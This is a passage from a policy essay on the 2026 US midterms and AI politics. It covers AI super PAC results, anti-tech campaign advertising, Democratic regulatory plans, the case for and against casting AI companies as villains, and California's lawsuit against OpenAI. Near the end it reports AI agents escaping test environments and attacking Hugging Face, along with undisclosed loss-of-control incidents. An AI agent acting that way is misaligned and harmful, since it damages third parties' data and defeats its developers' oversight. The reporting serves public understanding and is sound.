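Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so they would probably have beaten most of those nine Republicans without help from AI groups. They also took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including the first they had won in Kansas since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Roger Marshall, the Republican who held that seat, was one of Tomorrow Together's six targets.

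Cryptocurrency provides a rough comparison, as corporate donors in general did for tobacco. White reports that Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races, all with Republican candidates. Its one success, Ricketts, was also Public First's. The industry spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown from defeating Husted, but Brown won. Few Ohioans were probably voting about cryptocurrency. If Republicans with crypto money lost in much the same way as Republicans with AI money, the obvious explanation is that it was a bad year for Republicans.

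The groups' records also overlap. Flint and Buckhout count as losses for Leading the Future and as victories for Guardrails Alliance, so two elections supply four of the results people cite. Measuring the effect of the groups' spending would require comparing the swing against each targeted Republican with the swing in similar places where they did not spend.

Still, opponents used the industry's support against some candidates. Annie Andrews, who beat Graham, called her "Data Center Darline". One advertisement in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. The Anti-Saloon League had used the brewers' support against Governor Herrick in the same way, but its votes came from Herrick's own party. The results alone don't show whether Republicans deserted Graham over data centers or Democrats and independents turned out against her.

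Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded the morning after the election that AI did not seem to have decided votes except in certain local races and on ballot measures. Voters sided against data centers on those measures, including in Republican towns, on the same day that the parties' candidates were fighting over who was closer to the technology companies.

### Whose advertisements attacked the industry

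Tech Oversight searched broadcast captions and online advertising libraries from July 1 to October 30, 2026, for political advertisements about technology. It found them in 136 races for Congress or governor, including 86% of the Senate races and all the governors' races that forecasters rated as toss-ups. It says that between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran just two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech.

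The contrast is less dramatic than it looks because the earlier figure counts advertisements that mention Big Tech, while the later one counts races and uses a longer list of terms, including "data center", "surveillance" and "online safety". A 2026 race could be counted because a candidate was worried about a data center's effect on the local water supply. Tech Oversight also has a stake in the result, since it urges Democrats to keep using the message. But its search missed streaming television and some stations, so it may have undercounted for 2026. The increase is surely real, but nobody can reliably say how large it is.

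Many of the Democratic advertisements linked Republicans, technology companies and the cost of living. In Alaska, Senate candidate Mary Peltola said that Big Tech's data centers were raising people's bills. In Texas, James Talarico attacked Ken Paxton over donations from the industry. Another advertisement accused Ricketts of supporting tax giveaways to Meta, although Public First was supporting him. Democrats could still attack a Republican as a friend of the industry even if he agreed with the safety groups.

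These messages criticize the company and also accuse a Republican of serving it. That accusation is useful in an election, but it means a Republican viewer has to think worse of the Republican Party to agree with Talarico about Paxton. The same viewer could agree with Bannon that technology companies are oligarchs without thinking any worse of the party.

Republicans ran comparable advertisements too, though far fewer of them. Tech Oversight's total of 136 covers both parties, despite an introduction that speaks of more than 130 Democratic campaigns. Its breakdown is as follows:

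| Type of race | Democratic campaigns | Republican campaigns | Races in which at least one party used such messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| House | 91 | 18 | 100 |
| Senate | 16 | 2 | 17 |
| Governor | 18 | 8 | 19 |
| Total | 125 | 28 | 136 |

Democrats using such messages outnumbered Republicans by eight to one in Senate races and five to one in House races, but by only a little over two to one in races for governor. The totals imply that both parties used them in about seven of the 19 governors' races. Republicans running for governor had more room to criticise the industry. Governors have some say over data centers, and unlike members of Congress, these candidates did not have to explain why a Republican Congress had passed tax breaks for technology companies but no major restrictions on them.

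Despite the shortage of Republican advertisements, Semafor's *The year tech started losing* describes an anti-technology mood among Republicans as well, with the rising share prices of technology companies as a large exception. It cites the journalist Astead Herndon's account of how the backlash against data centers surprised both parties. Republican candidates could have appealed to this anger, but doing so in a federal race would have meant criticising their own president's policy.

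Executives had moved toward Trump by early 2025, and by the end of that year his administration was defending developers against the states. The Democratic advertising came later, a sequence that fits the rival mechanism. Leading the Future's spending fits it less well, since the network kept backing Democrats. Trump's executive order and Democrats' advertisements did more to give the industry a party label than its super PACs.

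### What a Democratic Congress changes

Senators from both parties tried to agree on an AI safety bill before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that they might introduce one within a week. Five days later, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill. But on the same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

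From January 2027, Democrats will decide which bills reach the floor, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to block a bill by ignoring it. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne lists several Democratic plans for AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wants independent experts to test leading models and the law to make clear that companies can be responsible when AI systems act harmfully. Chuck Schumer, who expected to become majority leader, prioritized protecting consumers from energy costs linked to data centers. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to regulate AI.

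Measures on testing, liability and electricity bills all have supporters in the left-right coalition, and Hawley had proposed federal testing. Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted to race China on AI while regulating frontier models as the government regulates nuclear weapons and airplanes. His position also accommodated Republicans who worry about falling behind.

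Democrats also want credit for regulating AI. In a letter of November 19, Senator Hickenlooper told the party's Senate leaders that they had "a two-year audition" before the presidential election (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He proposed a special Senate committee that would oversee AI while "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". He also asked Democrats to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human control. Bannon's allies might well support such a ban, but Republican senators would have less reason to help pass it if Democrats succeeded in presenting it as their own achievement.

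Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that his colleagues were still debating how to put guardrails in place quickly. Two weeks later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) described Democrats as arguing that AI's rapid growth required action.

Whatever they choose, they will need Republicans. Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even then, a bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted. More than twice that many Republicans in each chamber voted for tobacco regulation in 2009, but they were not defying a president of their own party.

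The wave made those votes harder to find in one way. It unseated Republicans in competitive seats, who had the most to gain from being seen to work with Democrats, and defeated most of the Republicans whom Public First had hoped to send to Washington. Many of the remaining Republicans probably have more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger than from a Democrat.

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. He also thought that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that legislation was much more likely than people expected. Hashim also thought strong AI legislation was much more likely after the election.

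Committee chairs can investigate without Republican votes or the president's signature. Greg Casar called for AI executives to testify under oath. In October, Zoe Lofgren of California and other senior House Democrats had already asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX about their security and about AI tools that had acted in ways their designers had not intended. Anthropic received the same questions as OpenAI, although its chief executive had given money to a network that helped elect Democrats.

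## Arguments for and against making frontier AI companies the villain

Lofgren and her colleagues sent five AI companies the same questions. Some campaigners go further and blame the whole industry for what AI may do to jobs, children and public safety. Others want equally strict rules but doubt that making the whole industry the villain would help to get them.

The argument for the strategy has three premises:

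1. People on the left and the right already distrust AI companies.
2. A named culprit mobilises people better than an abstract risk does.
3. Pressure on the culprit leads to binding rules.

All three conditions have to hold. Voters could hate the companies and still base their votes on inflation, or they could vote against the companies and get only a voluntary promise.

### Distrust on both sides

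In *Democrats Must Oppose the AI Industry*, published in the progressive magazine *The American Prospect*, Gyauch-Lewis and Moran (2025) made an early case for the first premise. They cited a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. They thought a Quinnipiac University poll was perhaps more telling. In that poll, households with incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives by three to one, while people earning below $50,000 expected more harm than good by two to one. A campaign against an elite could use that division, since both parties need the votes of people who are not rich.

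A year later, five Democratic strategists and pollsters interviewed for *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) said their party should confront the industry more aggressively. Winsor cites a Navigator poll of battleground voters in which 65% agreed that AI executives belong to a "corrupt elite" that profits from harmful, addictive products and uses the money to manipulate politics. The statement combines several accusations, so someone who only thought chatbots were addictive might have agreed with it.

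Bannon and Hawley make similar accusations from the right. In *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever* (2026), the business columnist Adrian Wooldridge finds Hawley and Sanders often "interchangeable" on the threat from AI. Some of the distrust is older than the AI companies' products. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the law professor Nathaniel Persily says many Americans doubt they will be among AI's winners because of what technology has done over the past 20 years.

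The political scientist Kyle Saunders objects that Democrats and Republicans are angry about AI for different reasons. His *AIPolitics 19* reports that in the spring about 20% of Democrats viewed AI favourably and 56% unfavourably, while Republicans split evenly at 33% each. He thinks Republicans mostly argue about who pays for data centers, which a company can negotiate. For many educated Democrats, he thinks, AI threatens the value of their degrees, which no company can easily fix. He admits, though, that older Democrats are more hostile to AI than the young graduates whose degrees are most at risk. Some Democrats also dislike AI's most visible owners, such as Musk and the investor Peter Thiel.

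If Saunders is right, part of the left's distrust is already partisan and will not attract Republicans, while companies may be able to overcome much of the right's distrust with money. But he also notes that the backlash against data centers has been strongest in Republican and rural areas. Voters in Festus, Missouri, voted out half their city council over one project. The poor reception of Trump's data center dividend is another reason to doubt that money alone would end the opposition.

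### Whether people need someone to blame

Alyssa Cass, who advised Alex Bores in his Manhattan primary, told Winsor that Americans know AI is a threat but don't know which party will stand up to it. She said politicians had no better way to show that they side with ordinary people than "taking on the AI oligarchs". Bannon also called the companies' leaders oligarchs in September.

Saunders describes a more cautious version of the idea from the political scientist Andy Hall, who expects a populist backlash if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people have a clear story that AI is the reason. Saunders sums up the condition as "a number moving, plus a villain". He adds that in a recession there would be several possible villains, including tariffs and interest rates, so campaigners would have to fight over which one people blamed.

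However, people can take a danger from AI seriously without a villain. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a September *Politico* survey that asked more than 2,000 adults to imagine they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity. Overall, 62% said they would stop and hope that other developers did too, with 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans giving this answer. The question cast respondents as the developers, so they had nobody to blame. Toscano and Stone also found more agreement with Pope Leo's appeal to the builders of AI than with Hawley's attack on an elite.

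Supporters of the strategy can reply that agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Wilkins infers from the survey that a pro-AI presidential candidate would lose badly, but people who say they would stop in a hypothetical laboratory may still choose a president for other reasons. The pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested did not make people significantly more willing to sign a petition, but perhaps one that named a company would have. Nobody has compared the two, so the premise that naming a villain mobilizes people rests mostly on the experience of campaigners, who remember the Anti-Saloon League's success better than they remember the failures of other campaigns that named a villain.

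### Whether pressure produces rules

The left's AI Populists have a plan to turn anger into law. Gage explains in *AI Factions* that they see harms such as surveillance and job losses as both serious in themselves and a way to recruit people for larger demands about wealth and power. Blocking data centers slows the industry and makes stricter policies seem more acceptable. Some insiders favour a "token tax", presumably a charge on the units of text that AI models process, to get the companies to negotiate.

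Events in the autumn of 2026 gave this plan little support. On September 29, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. As of December 2, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement, even though several of the companies' own leaders had been asking for regulation since September 12. An accord may even reduce the pressure for regulation, because politicians can point to it as action.

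That was a short period, though, and Republican leaders who opposed regulation controlled Congress throughout. In the Navigator poll that Winsor cites, 86% of battleground voters said it was important for the next Congress to set stricter safety standards for Big Tech. Meta's history also suggests that pressure can take years to work and may work through the courts first.

### Companies that ask for regulation

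Anyone who casts the whole industry as the villain has to explain why some of the accused are asking the government to restrain them. On November 30, 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the heads of several companies spoke out within hours of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the companies. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases.

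In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation".

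David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a big developer with one family of models can absorb. He argued that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Sacks had taken a different position in September. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that he answered Amodei's first appeal by telling the companies to slow down without waiting for permission. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The two positions are consistent if he mainly objects to legal obligations. But a company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that does not, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds them all.

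People who warn of regulatory capture also cast large AI companies as villains, with start-ups as the victims, but they conclude that the industry should be left alone. Populists who accuse the same companies of seeking monopoly could therefore unintentionally strengthen an argument against regulation.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs. Philip Morris supported tobacco regulation partly because it would hurt smaller brands more. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals are for frontier companies. A small firm with a custom model should therefore escape most of the burden if Congress defines "frontier" narrowly. A narrow definition would be hard to agree on, because safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Terry, writing in the conservative *National Review*, also reports that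 the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

Anthropic's funding of safety campaigns makes the industry even harder to treat as one villain. Gage reports that groups favouring AI regulation have raised less than 2% of their money from outside the industry. The largest donor to Guardrails Alliance, which wants to make AI money toxic, was an OpenAI employee. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. These employees could be valuable witnesses, as Frances Haugen was against Facebook, and some might keep quiet if campaigners treated everyone at the companies as an enemy.

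Critics of the industry have a good reply. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and had two profitable quarters and an upcoming stock market listing. Karpf argues that society should not entrust Amodei with so much power, even if his concern is sincere. Wooldridge adds that executives have made themselves targets by warning of terrible consequences and continuing anyway. Asking for a law is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders can't judge from it how safely the company behaves before Congress passes one.

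### Remedies that leave the models alone

Anger at a company does not settle what lawmakers should do about its most dangerous models. On September 13, the day after Amodei's first appeal, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that AI companies were responsible for making their products safe. The House had a vote scheduled that week on who should pay for data centers' electricity. Saunders contrasts the two in the title of his article. A politician can win credit for standing up to AI companies over power bills while leaving frontier models entirely to the companies.

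Allies may also believe they agree when they do not. Gage's guide shows that AI safety groups use "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. "Safety" can mean preventing human extinction, preventing biased decisions or protecting children, depending on the speaker. A bill promising safety and accountability could therefore attract a large coalition without requiring any tests of frontier models.

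Antitrust law could even hinder efforts to slow AI development. Altman and Brockman want developers to share limits on what they build, but agreements between rivals are suspect under competition law. Saunders mentions an antitrust bill that the companies had asked for. Populists who see the companies as would-be monopolists would have good reason to oppose such an antitrust exemption, while AI safety groups might see it as the fastest way to slow development.

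Supporters of the villain frame reply that people start with data centers and power bills and will ask for more once they are organised. The Anti-Saloon League moved from local bans to a constitutional amendment, but it wanted to abolish the alcohol trade from the beginning. Opponents of data centers have no such common goal. Gage reports that some AI Populists think it is a mistake to tie AI regulation to a moratorium on data centers, and that construction unions want the jobs that data centers bring.

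### When one party claims the cause

Many of the writers who most want to name a villain also want one party to benefit. Gyauch-Lewis and Moran addressed their argument to Democrats. Alex Jacquez, a former Sanders adviser, told Winsor that which party voters trust on AI was a "true jump ball" and "ripe for the taking". Several of the strategists Winsor interviewed expected 2028 to be the "AI election", and Winsor warned that Hawley could outflank Democrats if they waited.

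Republicans who hear the accusation mainly from Democrats may start to defend the companies, which would endanger a left-right campaign. Merkley and Stecula found signs of a similar backlash on climate. Saunders expects AI to "sort into partisan politics the same way trade and immigration did". He largely accepts the economist Arnold Kling's prediction that by 2028 the Democratic convention would boo anyone who made a pro-AI statement. Kling expects most Republicans to hear a similar statement without much cheering or booing, which would leave the parties divided even if few Republican voters wanted to defend the industry.

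There are two reasons to think Democratic restraint would not prevent this. First, Trump was already protecting AI companies before Democrats made them a common target in their advertisements. Second, Hawley is a threat to Democrats only because a Republican can win votes by attacking the industry. If both parties compete to be tougher on the industry, it remains a villain to both, and each party's ambition helps the campaign.

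That competition would depend on Republicans being willing to criticise Trump's policy. Hawley and Bannon can do so more easily than most because they have their own followings.

### Attacks on people

In the early hours of April 6, 2026, someone fired more than a dozen shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center in his district. A note left at his door read "No data centers". Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Neither attack injured anyone. Federal prosecutors said the man they charged with attacking Altman's home had been carrying a document about the threat AI posed to humanity.

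These facts don't show that a campaign caused either attack, and they don't point to villain frames in particular. The note at Gibson's house concerned a local building dispute. The document that prosecutors described concerned a danger that AI safety groups often explain without accusing anyone of malice, and abstract risks like this can also frighten people.

Still, casting companies as villains gives angry people a specific target. Wooldridge expects resentment of AI to produce conspiracy theories and perhaps a new type of terrorism, though he thinks much depends on how governments handle the transition. He recalls that the Luddites, English textile workers who feared for their livelihoods, smashed more than 1,000 machines between 1811 and 1817, and that the government used up to 14,000 troops against them. Today, local officials are especially vulnerable to attack because they live near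 the people they have angered and rarely have guards.

Organisers can answer that legal campaigns give people an alternative to violence. Nan Goldin's group named the Sacklers constantly and held its protests inside museums. Residents of Festus and Piqua voted officials out of office. Campaigners can also criticise a company's decisions without targeting executives' homes and families. Someone who hears their message could still break the law, and another attack could discredit critics who had nothing to do with it.

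### Blaming conduct: California against OpenAI

One alternative is to accuse a specific company of specific acts. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI over how it tests unreleased models. The suit centers on an incident in July, when about 700 of the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

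Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the most damaging allegation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) adds that Bonta accuses the company of ignoring signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment, removing safeguards while experimenting with its models, and obstructing his investigation.

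The state relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, the claim New Mexico used against Meta. It wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, though it could count them differently. The orders Bonta wants are likely to matter more, because they could change how OpenAI develops and tests its models.

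OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Its defence is awkward, because a problem that every developer shares is an argument for rules that cover them all. The main weakness of blaming a company for its conduct is that an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and would come after an incident that regulation is supposed to prevent.

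Attorneys general from both parties can use this approach. Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. By November at least eight states had sued the company over its chatbot. California and Florida can each ask a court to stop conduct they consider illegal without agreeing about superintelligence, or even about which of OpenAI's products is the problem.

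### Blaming competition, or praising careful companies

Another alternative is to blame the race between companies, a point on which Karpf and Amodei agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom", and Karpf wrote that companies racing for market share were a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. Even the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, in its complaint against OpenAI, blamed an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" as well as greed.

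This explanation leads directly to rules for every developer, without anyone having to show that one executive is worse than another. But it is unlikely to make people angry, because it blames a race between companies rather than a person. Companies can also use it as an excuse by saying that a less careful rival would take their place if they stopped. Altman and Brockman defend competition by saying that it gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power", an argument many critics of monopoly would accept. Johnson and others who oppose a moratorium extend the race to China and treat it as a reason to go faster.

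Amodei prefers to reward good behaviour. He has described Anthropic's purpose as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Praise could encourage a company to break with its rivals, as Philip Morris did over tobacco regulation, and make it harder for those rivals to claim that stricter rules are impossible. According to Amodei, Anthropic had recently delayed work on its next model by six weeks, the kind of decision campaigners might want to reward.

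Gage describes Anthropic as a hypocrite to some AI safety advocates and the best hope to others. In November 2026, the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. Admirers could cite the disclosure, and critics the fact that a careful company had built models that could find the attack. Outsiders could better judge which companies deserved praise if independent auditors worked inside them, but Congress has not yet required that.
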